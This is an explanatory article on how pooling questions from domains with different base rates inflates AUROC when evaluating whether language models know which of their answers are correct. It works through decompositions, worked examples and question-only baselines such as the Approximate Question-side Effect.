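# How pooling domains inflates AUROC in tests of whether language models know what they know

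## What a self-knowledge predictor is and how AUROC scores it

Large language models phrase wrong answers as fluently as right ones. A self-knowledge predictor is a score meant to tell whether a language model answers a given question correctly. The score may come from a small classifier on the model's internal activations, from the probabilities the model assigns to words, or from the model's stated confidence, such as 80%. Researchers usually summarise the quality of such a score with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), and they often compute it over questions from many subjects at once. If the model is accurate in some subjects and weak in others, a score can reach a respectable AUROC by identifying the subject of each question, even if it cannot tell which questions within a subject the model gets right.

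*HARISSA*, a preprint by Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026), describes a system that uses predictor scores to decide when a small model should reason at length and when a person should take the question instead. The system is built for models that run on local hardware, where no larger model is available to take over hard questions. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the on-device version passed 8.7% of questions to a person. This removed 32% of the wrong answers the system would otherwise have delivered, nearly four times what passing on the same share at random would remove.

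### The task

In most experiments, researchers put a question to the model, record its answer and mark the answer correct or wrong. They also store some information about how the model processed the question, such as its internal activations. The predictor turns this information into a score. In the preprint *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) write the resulting data as pairs (*s*, *k*), where *s* is the stored information and *k* is the mark. Predicting *k* from *s* is then ordinary two-class classification. The mark applies only to the model tested, because another model may get a different mark on the same question.

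How researchers mark a model's answers affects the result. For trivia, comparing the text with a reference answer may be enough, while for code researchers run unit tests. When a model samples its answers with some randomness, it can get the same question both right and wrong, so researchers have to decide what counts as success. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Conference on Language Modeling, 2026), Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues tried several definitions on mathematics problems. For one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, their predictor reached an AUROC of 0.84 when success meant that a single deterministic answer was correct, and 0.76 when it meant that the most frequent of five sampled answers was correct.

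Some predictors score the question before the model has written anything, while others score the finished answer. Scores computed after the answer tend to be better because the answer is extra evidence. In the HARISSA experiments on MedQA, a predictor on the model's state before the answer reached an AUROC of 0.63, and one on its state at the end of the answer reached 0.83. On BBH, a set of general reasoning tasks, the gap was smaller (0.81 and 0.92). Seo and colleagues nevertheless prefer to study prediction before the answer. They argue that once the answer is available, the task may become reading comprehension, where the predictor judges a piece of text and relies little on the model's own state of knowledge.

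### Where the score comes from

A hidden-state probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input. Each layer of a language model computes a long vector of numbers, the hidden state, for every token (a word or a piece of one). Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in the preprint *No Answer Needed*, took the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had produced any answer. They averaged these vectors separately over the questions the model went on to answer correctly and the questions it got wrong, then subtracted the second average from the first. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and they scored each new question by how far its hidden state lies along that direction.

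A trained head is an extra output that researchers add to the language model and train, often adjusting the whole model as they do so. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard example, a "probability that I know" head trained to estimate from the question alone how often the model's sampled answers would be right.

Stated confidence requires no training or access to a model's internals, so it suits commercial models that outsiders can reach only through an interface. In the preprint *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to state their confidence, from 0 to 100%, before and after attempting each problem. On mathematics problems, Claude's confidence was no better than chance before solving, with an AUROC of 0.500, but reached 0.791 afterward. On logic puzzles, its AUROC fell from 0.767 before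 solving to 0.695 after, though the two confidence intervals overlapped.

The last source is token probability. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a model that spreads its probability over many tokens is, roughly speaking, unsure. Seo and colleagues averaged the few highest probabilities for the first token of the answer. On Mintaka, a set of factual questions, this average gave an AUROC of about 0.65 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 0.77 for a probe on the same model's hidden states. Token probabilities can also be used after the answer is complete. Alkiek and colleagues used the likelihood of the whole generated answer as one of their comparison scores.

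### AUROC as a comparison of pairs

These scores come on very different scales. A stated confidence is a percentage, while a probe's output is a distance that can be negative. AUROC puts them on an equal footing because it uses only the order in which a score ranks the answers. It is the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting one half. Carrington, Fieguth and colleagues (2020), in *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data*, give the formula, which in the present terms is

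$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{PN}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\sum_{j=1}^{N} H\big(g(p_i)-g(n_j)\big)$$

Here *P* is the number of correct answers, *N* is the number of wrong answers, and *g* is the score. *H* equals 1 if the difference is positive, ½ if it is zero, and 0 if it is negative.

For example, suppose a model answers six questions. It gets three right, with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and three wrong, with scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. This gives 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

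| | Wrong, 0.8 | Wrong, 0.6 | Wrong, 0.3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Correct, 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Correct, 0.6 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1½ |

The correct answer at 0.9 outranks all three wrong ones. The one at 0.7 ranks below the overconfident mistake at 0.8 and above the other two. The one at 0.6 ranks below one wrong answer, ties with another and outranks the third. Counting the tie as half, the total is 6½ out of 9, so the AUROC is about 0.72. Scores that put every correct answer above every wrong one would give an AUROC of 1, and random scores would give 0.5 on average.

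The name AUROC comes from a second way to compute the same number. We choose a threshold and accept every answer that scores at least that much. In this example, a threshold of 0.9 accepts one of the three correct answers and none of the wrong ones, and a threshold of 0.8 accepts one of each. Plotting the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted, for every possible threshold, gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it is again 6.5/9.

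AUROC owes much of its popularity to covering all thresholds at once and depending only on the order of the scores. In deployment somebody has to choose a threshold, and a hospital will choose a stricter one than a quiz app, but AUROC lets researchers compare predictors before anyone has settled on a use. Rescaling the scores also leaves AUROC unchanged if their order stays the same. Squaring all six scores above turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.3 into 0.09, and every comparison in the table comes out as before. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), a preprint, chooses AUROC because the percentages that models state are often on the wrong scale but may still rank answers usefully.

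AUROC has another advantage when most answers are correct. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), also a preprint, compares a trained confidence head with a rule that accepts every answer, on data where 81% of the answers are correct. The F1-score combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that are accepted, and the rule scores higher on it than the head, 0.89 to 0.84. The rule's AUROC is only 0.50, against 0.88 for the head, which much better reflects how well each distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones.

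### Discrimination and calibration

AUROC measures discrimination, the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. Calibration is a different property. A score is calibrated if it can be read as a probability, so that about 70% of the answers scored 70% are correct. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error, which is zero when calibration is perfect. To compute it, they sort answers into bins by score, take the gap between the mean score and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps.

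Either property can occur without the other. A predictor that gives every correct answer a score of 0.02 and every wrong one 0.01 has an AUROC of 1, but its scores are useless as probabilities. A predictor that gives all six questions of the worked example a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, since the model got half of them right, but it discriminates no better than chance. Chen, Sahiner and colleagues (2016), in *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease*, showed that this holds generally for diagnostic tests, where much of this vocabulary comes from. An earlier proof had put the maximum AUROC of a perfectly calibrated model at 0.83, but it relied on an unnecessary assumption that the scores spread evenly over the whole range. Chen and colleagues constructed a classifier whose scores can be perfectly calibrated at any AUROC from 0.5 to 1.

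Language models show the same separation between calibration and discrimination in practice. In Kale's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence before solving had a calibration error of 0.071 and an AUROC of 0.656 on trivia questions. On logic puzzles, the calibration error was much larger, at 0.341, but the AUROC was higher, at 0.767. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), a preprint that compares more than ten methods on six datasets, likewise finds that the methods that discriminate best are often not the best calibrated. So better calibration won't necessarily fix a weakness in a reported AUROC. Rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves the AUROC unchanged, including any part of it that came from recognising the subject.

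### Domains, pooling and splits

AUROC uses every pair of one correct and one wrong answer, regardless of where the two questions came from, so the choice of questions matters.

A domain is a labelled group of questions, such as a subject, a dataset or a type of relation (a person's birthplace, a country's capital). A domain's base rate is the share of its questions that the model answers correctly. Base rates can differ widely between domains. Seo and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on ParaRel, a collection of short factual queries, and found that domain base rates tended towards 0 or 1 rather than clustering around one half.

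A pooled AUROC is computed over questions from all domains together. A within-domain AUROC uses only pairs in which the correct and the wrong answer come from the same domain. The two can differ widely for the same predictor. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), a preprint, collects stated confidences from 33 models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. One of those models has a pooled AUROC of 0.712, but its AUROC is 0.889 within the applied subjects and 0.485, about chance, within the natural sciences. Someone who saw only the pooled figure and used the model for chemistry would trust its confidence far too much.

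Predictors that need training require separate training and test questions. A random split divides the questions by chance, so the test set normally contains the same domains as the training set. The preprint *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses this design. Its probe, which predicts whether a model's code will pass its tests, reaches a mean AUROC of 0.881 over 50 random splits. A held-out-domain split keeps every domain in the test set out of training. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues held out whole datasets, training their probe on general trivia and testing it on subjects such as the birth years of notable people. Under a random split, a probe can learn each domain's base rate in training and apply it in the test, but a held-out-domain split prevents it from doing this directly.

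Seo and colleagues illustrate the resulting problem with a model that is strong in science and weak in history. A predictor for this model could give every science question the same high score and every history question the same low score. Because scores tie within each subject, it cannot identify which science questions the model will get wrong or which history questions it will get right. It still does well in a pooled test, because many of the correct answers are about science and many of the wrong ones are about history, and in each such pair the correct answer has the higher score. But a user who wants to know whether to trust the model on the date of a particular treaty would learn only that the question is about history.

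## How pooling domains raises AUROC

Suppose the model in that example answers 1,000 science questions and 1,000 history questions. It gets 800 of the science questions and 200 of the history questions right, so its base rates are 80% and 20%. Across both domains, it gives 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 wrong ones, which form a million pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The pairs fall into four blocks, depending on which domain each answer came from.

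| | Wrong, science (200) | Wrong, history (800) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, science (800) | 160,000 | 640,000 |
| Correct, history (200) | 40,000 | 160,000 |

The two blocks of 160,000 pairs are within-domain and make up 32% of the total. The other 680,000 pairs (68%) are cross-domain, and in 640,000 of them the correct answer is about science and the wrong one is about history.

A domain-only predictor gives every question in a domain the same score, here 0.8 for science and 0.2 for history. It ranks those 640,000 pairs correctly and the other 40,000 incorrectly, and it ties on the 320,000 within-domain pairs. Counting each tie as half a correct pair gives 800,000 out of a million, so its pooled AUROC is 0.80. Within each domain its AUROC is 0.50.

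### The pair decomposition

The same count works for any number of domains. Let *q<sub>g</sub>* be the share of all questions that belong to domain *g*, let *π<sub>g</sub>* be the base rate in that domain, and let *p* be the model's accuracy over all questions. A randomly drawn correct answer comes from domain *g* with probability *q<sub>g</sub>π<sub>g</sub>*/*p*. A randomly drawn wrong answer comes from domain *h* with probability *q<sub>h</sub>*(1−*π<sub>h</sub>*)/(1−*p*). AUROC draws the two answers independently, so we can multiply these probabilities and add up over all combinations of domains:

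$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \sum_{g}\sum_{h}\frac{q_g\pi_g\,q_h(1-\pi_h)}{p(1-p)}\,A_{gh}$$

Here *A<sub>gh</sub>* is the probability that a correct answer from domain *g* gets a higher score than a wrong answer from domain *h*, with ties counting half. The terms with *g* = *h* compare answers from the same domain. Collecting them separately from the rest gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \lambda W + (1-\lambda)\,C, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sum_g q_g^2\,\pi_g(1-\pi_g)}{p(1-p)}$$

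*W* is the within-domain AUROC, with each domain weighted by its number of pairs. *C* is the AUROC on cross-domain pairs, and λ is the share of all pairs that lie within a domain. In the science and history example, λ is 0.32. The domain-only predictor has *W* = 0.50 and *C* = 640,000/680,000, or about 0.94, so its pooled AUROC is 0.32 × 0.50 + 0.68 × 0.94 = 0.80, as before.

This decomposition comes from research on fairness. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) splits AUROC into comparisons within and between groups of people, and calls the between-group values xAUC. One example uses records of 6,167 defendants from the debate over COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Kallus and Zhou trained a model to rank people who did not reoffend above people who committed a violent offence. Its AUROC was similar within each group,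 at 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for white defendants. But it ranked Black defendants who did not reoffend above white defendants who did in only 60.4% of pairs, compared with 81.3% when the groups were swapped.

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, applied the same two measures to clinical risk scores. Sudjianto and Liu (2025) derive the decomposition again in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, a preprint about credit and fraud models. They describe it as the first of its kind, although Kallus and Zhou had published theirs six years earlier. The preprint's example has six cases in two clusters. The overall AUROC is 8/9, or 0.889, but in one cluster the score ranks only one of the two pairs correctly. In the notation above, *W* is 0.75 and *C* is 1, and five of the nine pairs are between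 clusters.

### How few pairs lie within a domain

In most benchmarks λ is much smaller than 0.32. If there are *K* domains of equal size, the formula for λ simplifies to

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{K}\left(1-\frac{V}{p(1-p)}\right)$$

where *V* is the variance of the base rates across domains. The bracket is at most 1, so λ can't exceed 1/*K*, and it reaches 1/*K* only if all the base rates are the same. In the example *V* is 0.09 and *p*(1−*p*) is 0.25, which gives ½ × 0.64 = 0.32, as before.

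MMLU has 57 subjects. If they were all the same size, at most 1/57 of the pairs, or 1.75%, would compare two answers from the same subject. The rest, at least 98%, would compare answers from different subjects, such as a correct answer about marketing and a wrong answer about abstract algebra. When domains differ in size, λ, the share of same-domain pairs, is at most the largest domain's share of the questions. So if no subject supplies more than 5% of a benchmark's questions, at least 95% of the pairs are cross-domain.

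Differences in base rates reduce λ further. A domain where the model gets everything right, or everything wrong, has no within-domain pairs. Seo and colleagues found base rates near 0 or 1 with Llama-3-8B on ParaRel. With two domains of equal size and base rates of 95% and 5%, λ is under 0.10, and a predictor that uses only the domain has a pooled AUROC of 0.95.

Even when λ is small, a predictor's information about individual questions can affect pooled AUROC, because it can also help on cross-domain pairs. But on those pairs its effect is mixed with the effect of information about the domain, and pooled AUROC can't separate the two.

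### The AUROC of a domain-only predictor

How much can a predictor gain from the domain alone? Take two domains *g* and *h*, where *g* has the higher base rate, and score all of *g* above all of *h*. Pairs with the correct answer in *g* and the wrong one in *h* have weight *q<sub>g</sub>q<sub>h</sub>π<sub>g</sub>*(1−*π<sub>h</sub>*), and the predictor gets them all right. Pairs the other way round have weight *q<sub>g</sub>q<sub>h</sub>π<sub>h</sub>*(1−*π<sub>g</sub>*), and it gets them all wrong. Compared with guessing, it gains half of the former weight and loses half of the latter. The difference between the weights is just *q<sub>g</sub>q<sub>h</sub>*(*π<sub>g</sub>*−*π<sub>h</sub>*), because the products of the two base rates cancel. Adding up over all pairs of domains gives

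$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{domain only}} = \frac{1}{2}+\frac{\sum_{g<h} q_g q_h\,|\pi_g-\pi_h|}{2p(1-p)}$$

For science and history, the sum is ¼ × 0.6 = 0.15. Dividing by 2 × 0.25 gives 0.30, and adding ½ gives an AUROC of 0.80. The formula also gives the highest AUROC possible for a predictor that assigns all questions in a domain the same score, because the best such a predictor can do is order the domains by base rate.

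If all the base rates are equal, the sum is zero and knowing the domain does not raise AUROC. With two equal domains whose base rates lie symmetrically around 50%, the AUROC equals the higher base rate, so 60% and 40% give 0.60, and 90% and 10% give 0.90. The same gap raises AUROC more when the model is mostly right or mostly wrong, because *p*(1−*p*) is then smaller. For example, base rates of 95% and 75% are 20 points apart, just like 60% and 40%, but they give about 0.70.

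A wide spread of base rates over many subjects has a similar effect. Suppose 57 equal subjects have base rates evenly spaced from 30% to 90%. The model's overall accuracy is then 60%, and a predictor that outputs only the subject's base rate has a pooled AUROC of 0.71. Under 2% of the pairs lie within a subject, so nearly all of that 0.71 comes from comparing questions in different subjects.

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), a preprint, evaluates ways to estimate how hard benchmark tasks are for AI agents without running any agents on them. The score for each attempt is the agent's ability minus the task's predicted difficulty, and the AUROC measures how well these scores rank successful attempts above failed ones. Giving every task the same difficulty produces an AUROC of 0.715, because stronger agents succeed more often. Giving each task the mean difficulty of its benchmark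 raises this to 0.806. Difficulties estimated from the agents' actual results reach 0.937, the upper limit for this data. The benchmark label alone therefore covers about two-fifths of the distance between a constant difficulty and the upper limit, even though it contains no information about which tasks within a benchmark are hard.

Shuffling the marks within each group isolates the same effect, because it destroys any relation between score and mark within a group but keeps each group's base rate. In *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), a preprint on eye-tracking, researchers predicted correctness from people's eye movements over several programs. After they shuffled the marks within each program, the dispersion of eye movements still had an average AUROC of 0.71. It stayed above the chance level of 0.5 because both dispersion and the base rate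 differ between programs.

The effect is sometimes small. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), also a preprint, describes models that predict patients' age group, self-reported race and sex from tissue images. Computing the AUROC within clusters of cases lowered it by only about 0.02 for age group and 0.01 for race and sex, averaged over organs. When the researchers assigned cases to clusters at random, the AUROC changed by less than 0.001. The decomposition predicts this because random clusters have roughly the same base rates and score distributions, so comparing cases from different clusters is no easier than comparing cases within one.

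*Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026), another preprint, avoids the problem by reporting an AUROC for each group of patients and then combining these figures. The stated reason is that a single AUROC over all patients could reward a model for telling apart groups with different response rates.

### How little within-domain skill may add

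In the science and history example, the domain-only predictor could be improved to partly distinguish the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong within each domain. If this raises its AUROC within each domain from 0.50 to 0.60, and all science questions still score above all history questions, the pooled AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.32 × 0.60 + 0.64 = 0.832. The pooled increase is about a third of the within-domain increase, and with 57 equal subjects it would be less than a fiftieth.

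Even perfect ranking within both domains would raise the pooled AUROC only to 0.96, because the 40,000 pairs with a correct history answer and a wrong science answer would still be in the wrong order. To order those pairs correctly, the predictor has to score some history questions above some science questions.

Real predictors seldom separate domains completely. Kallus and Zhou give a formula for scores that follow normal distributions, and it shows what happens in between:

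$$A_{gh}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{g}^{+}-\mu_{h}^{-}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{g}^{+})^2+(\sigma_{h}^{-})^2}}\right)$$

The plus sign marks correct answers and the minus sign wrong ones, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of their scores, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. We assume that all the scores have the same spread, that correct answers score higher than wrong ones by the same amount on average in both domains, and that all science scores are shifted upward equally. We can describe the size of the shift by the chance that a science answer outscores a history answer when both are correct or both are wrong.

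| Chance that science outscores history at the same mark | Pooled AUROC if within-domain AUROC is 0.50 | Pooled AUROC if within-domain AUROC is 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no shift) | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 69% | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 84% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 98% | 0.79 | 0.83 |

With no shift, the pooled and within-domain AUROCs agree. A moderate shift raises the pooled AUROC by 0.10 or more. Two predictors in the table have a pooled AUROC of 0.70. One has no ability to rank questions within a domain, while the other has some ability and reacts less to the domain. A reader can't tell them apart from the pooled AUROC alone.

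### How pooling can hide skill

Pooling lowers the AUROC when a predictor gives higher scores to the domain where the model is less accurate. A predictor could rank every correct answer above every wrong one within science and within history, but score every history answer above every science answer. It would rank the 320,000 within-domain pairs correctly, along with the 40,000 pairs of a correct history answer and a wrong science answer. It would get the other 640,000 pairs wrong. Its pooled AUROC would be 0.36, worse than guessing, even though its AUROC within each domain would be 1.

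This could happen to a predictor whose confidence scale shifts between domains. For example, token probabilities may be lower for long technical answers than for short ones, whether or not the answers are correct. If the model does better in the domain with long answers, this shift lowers the pooled AUROC. Someone who sees a pooled AUROC of 0.36 might discard a predictor that needs only a separate threshold for each domain.

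Base rates don't have to differ for this to happen. In the preprint *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) construct a score for groups that all have a base rate of 50%. The score is four times the group's number, plus one if the answer is correct. Within every group it is perfect. Between groups it follows the arbitrary numbering and does no better than chance, so the pooled AUROC is

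$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_g q_g^2$$

With two equal groups this is 0.75, with ten it is 0.55, and with 57 it is 0.509, which in most papers would count as no signal.

In *Towards Model-Agnostic Post-Hoc Adjustment for Balancing Ranking Fairness and Algorithm Utility*, Cui, Pan and colleagues (2020) show how much AUROC can depend on the order between groups. They take nine cases in two groups and combine them into one ranking, keeping the order within each group fixed. One way of interleaving the groups gives an AUROC of 0.56, and another gives 0.83.

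On real data the change can be much smaller. Kallus and Zhou rescaled the COMPAS scores of one group with an increasing function, which preserves the order within that group. They chose the function to make the two between-group values nearly equal, which moved them from 0.604 and 0.813 to 0.724 and 0.716. The overall AUROC fell only from 0.743 to 0.730, because the rise in one value and the fall in the other mostly cancelled out.

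These are cases of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. The best-known cases compare rates. For example, a treatment can have the higher recovery rate among both mild and severe cases and still have the lower rate overall, if doctors give it mainly to the severe cases. Averaging with the same weights prevents this, because an average of group values always lies between the lowest and the highest. Pooled AUROC can fall outside that range because it also depends on *C*, which belongs to no single domain. In the science and history example, the pooled value can be 0.80 when both within-domain values are 0.50, or 0.36 when both are 1.

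Statisticians discuss this under the name "collapsibility". A measure is collapsible, roughly, if its overall value is a weighted average of its values in the groups. AUROC is not collapsible in this sense. Movahhedrad and colleagues cite an August 2026 preprint by Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, *Collapsibility of performance metrics in clinical predictive AI*.

The same problem arises with maps. Ecologists use AUROC to test models that predict where a species lives, and geologists use it for models that predict where mineral deposits are. In their preprint *ROC curves for spatial point patterns and presence-absence data*, Baddeley, Rubak and colleagues (2025) warn that AUROC can change markedly when researchers look at only part of the study region, and that this produces instances of Simpson's paradox. For example, if a map of a forest species includes a stretch of open sea, a model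 that can only tell land from water will rank many places correctly, but it won't help anyone find the species within the forest. The choice of map boundaries therefore affects AUROC in the same way as the choice of subjects in a benchmark.

### Calibration, Brier score and abstention

The domain-only predictor also scores well on other common measures. It is perfectly calibrated because its two scores, 0.8 and 0.2, are the two domains' base rates. A paper reporting its AUROC of 0.80 and calibration error of zero would seem to describe an excellent self-knowledge predictor.

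The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. For a science question, the domain-only predictor's error is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the answer is correct and 0.8² = 0.64 if it is wrong. With 80% correct, the average is 0.16, and history gives 0.16 too. A predictor that says 0.5 for every question has a Brier score of 0.25. Researchers often report the relative improvement over such a constant, the Brier skill score, which here is 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36. (The reversed predictor's AUROC was also 0.36, but that is a coincidence.)

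The Brier skill score of a predictor that outputs each domain's base rate is *V*/(*p*(1−*p*)), the variance of the base rates divided by the variance of the marks. The same ratio reduces λ when the domains have equal size. As the base rates move apart, the domain alone explains more of the outcomes, and fewer pairs remain for testing whether a predictor captures anything else. For the 57 subjects with base rates from 30% to 90%, this predictor has a skill score of only 0.13 but an AUROC of 0.71.

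Because the Brier score is additive, Sudjianto and Liu recommend reporting it alongside AUROC. The overall score is the average of the cluster scores, weighted by cluster size, with no term for comparisons between clusters. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome, is also additive. Additivity helps show which domain contributes most to the error, but a predictor can still improve its score by using the domain alone. In the science and history example, the domain-only predictor has a log loss of 0.500, against 0.693 for a constant prediction of 0.5.

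The predictor's skill score above is positive because it is measured against a constant equal to the overall accuracy. Within each domain, a constant equal to that domain's base rate has the same Brier score as the predictor, 0.16, so the skill score measured against that constant is zero in both science and history.

In selective answering, a system answers only when the score is high enough and otherwise abstains or passes the question to a person. Without a predictor, the model in the example is right 50% of the time. If it abstains whenever the domain-only predictor's score is below 0.5, it answers all the science questions and none of the history questions, and 80% of its answers are correct. A user who asks about both subjects does benefit, but one who asks only about science gets the same 200 wrong answers as before, and one who asks only about history gets no answers.

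Better ranking within the domains would make no difference at this threshold. The predictor with a within-domain AUROC of 0.60 also ranks every science question above every history question, so a system that answers the top-scoring half answers the same 1,000 questions and gets the same 80% right. The better ranking matters only if the system has to choose among questions in the same domain, which happens when it answers fewer than 1,000 questions (only some of the science) or more than 1,000 (all of the science and some of the history).

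The reversed predictor does far worse under a single threshold. If a system answers only the half of the questions with the highest scores, it answers all the history questions and none of the science questions, and only 20% of its answers are correct. With a separate threshold for each domain, the system could use the same scores to answer only the questions that the model gets right, 800 in science and 200 in history.

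## How predictors pick up the domain, and baselines that measure it

Researchers rarely give a probe the domain of a question, but the hidden states contain that information anyway. A language model has to represent a question's topic and format to continue the text sensibly, since an answer to a yes/no question starts differently from a date or a person's name. The preprint *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) gives an example with 784 questions put to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. A linear classifier trained on the hidden states identified with 98.2% accuracy whether a question was about something after the end of the model's training data. The model correctly answered 19.5% of the questions about this later period and 47.3% of the others, so the same information also helps to predict correctness.

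A probe trained on correctness picks this up without any special encouragement. In the science and history example, science supplies 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Suppose the hidden states reveal the topic but contain nothing about whether the model knows a particular answer. Correct and wrong answers in science then have the same average hidden state, *m<sub>S</sub>*, and those in history have the same average, *m<sub>H</sub>*. The direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe uses, the average for correct answers minus the average for wrong ones, is then

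$$(0.8\,m_S+0.2\,m_H)-(0.2\,m_S+0.8\,m_H)=0.6\,(m_S-m_H)$$

This direction runs from history to science, so the probe's score depends only on the topic.

Classifiers trained to minimise a loss also pick up the domain, because predicting each domain's base rate instead of a constant lowers the log loss. A classifier can estimate a base rate fairly well from a few dozen examples, whereas a sign that the model has stored a particular fact may be faint and hard to find among thousands of dimensions. Seo and colleagues likewise argue that probes tend to rely on information about the question because it is an easier shortcut.

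Kazei used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states down into thousands of separate features, to look for signs of wrong answers. The features most typical of wrong answers reflected topic, phrasing and answer format, and none marked wrong answers in general. The search covered only one autoencoder, which captured about half of the variation in the hidden states, so the search could have missed a general sign of wrong answers.

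### Topic, question type and answer key

In the science and history example, the shortcut is topic. Seo and colleagues add that a model weak in history may still know about Abraham Lincoln. A person in that position would notice that they could answer a question about Lincoln, but a predictor that had learned only that the model is weak in history would give the question a low score. A system using that predictor would then withhold a correct answer.

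The type of question matters because some questions are easier to guess. A model that knows nothing about the subject still gets about half of yes/no questions right, but it will almost never guess a person's name. On Mintaka, the set of factual questions, Llama-3-8B answered 72.8% of the yes/no questions correctly and 40.1% of those asking for a number. On an equal mix of the two, a predictor that used only the question type would have an AUROC of 0.67, by the formula for domain-only predictors. Some of the model's correct answers would be lucky guesses, which no measure of its knowledge could predict.

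Flawed answer keys create a third shortcut. One question in ParaRel, the collection of short factual queries, is what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in, and the only answer marked correct is "physics". Bernoulli also worked in mathematics and medicine, so a model that answers "mathematics" is right but gets marked wrong. If this happens often, a probe can raise its AUROC by giving low scores to all questions about people's fields of work. The probe has then learned a fault in the dataset, and correcting the answer key would lower its AUROC. Mintaka largely avoids this problem because its questions include enough detail that only one answer fits. A question whose answer is the director of *Goodfellas*, for example, also specifies that he studied film at New York University.

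Seo and colleagues list further cues. One is whether a question's answer changes over time, as with "How old is Barack Obama?", because models often get such questions wrong. The SelfAware dataset, which other researchers built to test whether models know their limits, labels questions such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable for every model. Because the labels don't depend on the model, a predictor can do well on the dataset using only the question.

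### The Approximate Question-side Effect

Any list of such cues will probably be incomplete, so Seo and colleagues estimate the cues' total effect. They treat a hidden state as a mixture of question-side information, such as topic and format, and model-side information, such as whether the model has stored the answer. Their measure, the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE), is the score of a question-only baseline, a predictor with no access to the tested model's internal states or answers.

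To compute it, they first put the questions to Llama-3-8B and mark its answers. They then pass each question through sBERT, a sentence encoder that turns a text into a vector, and train a small neural network to predict Llama's marks from these vectors. With only 22.7 million parameters, sBERT can represent what a question is about but should know few of the answers. The AUROC of this network on the test questions is the AQE. A second network with the same architecture learns from Llama's own hidden states, and the difference between the two serves as the estimate of self-awareness:

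$$\text{model-side effect}\approx \mathrm{AUROC}(\text{probe})-\mathrm{AQE}$$

ParaRel has the highest AQE, at 0.826. Its base rates are so extreme that recognising the type of relation is enough to predict most marks. The AQE is 0.701 on HotpotQA, whose questions mostly require combining two facts, and 0.694 on Explain, where the model writes a longer explanation of a person, place or work. It is lower on three other sets of factual questions: 0.684 on HaluEval, 0.681 on SimpleQuestions and 0.667 on Mintaka. Earlier studies reported AUROCs above 0.80 for predictors on datasets of this kind, a level that a predictor can reach on ParaRel without any access to the model.

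Seo and colleagues then tried to remove some of the shortcuts. On ParaRel they trained on 15 relation types and tested on 16 others. On Mintaka they removed yes/no and numerical questions, trained on books, films, music and sports, and tested on history, geography, politics and video games. Explain takes its subjects from Mintaka, so they split it by domain in the same way. On HotpotQA they kept the domains unchanged but removed "comparison" questions, which ask for a yes or no or a choice between two options.

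| Dataset | Control | Baseline (AQE) | Probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | New domains | 0.826 → 0.576 | 0.888 → 0.703 | 0.062 → 0.128 |
| Mintaka | Fewer types, new domains | 0.667 → 0.616 | 0.771 → 0.728 | 0.104 → 0.112 |
| HotpotQA | No comparison questions | 0.701 → 0.554 | 0.806 → 0.732 | 0.104 → 0.178 |
| Explain | New domains | 0.694 → 0.619 | 0.847 → 0.686 | 0.153 → 0.067 |

The gaps are differences between unrounded scores. AUROC falls for both the baseline and the probe on every dataset, with the largest drops on ParaRel. Seo and colleagues conclude that much of the performance in published results comes from shortcuts, and that probes use model-side information more once the shortcuts are gone. The gap widens on ParaRel, which fits the second claim. On Explain, the gap shrinks by more than half, which they take as a sign that probes generalise poorly to long answers.

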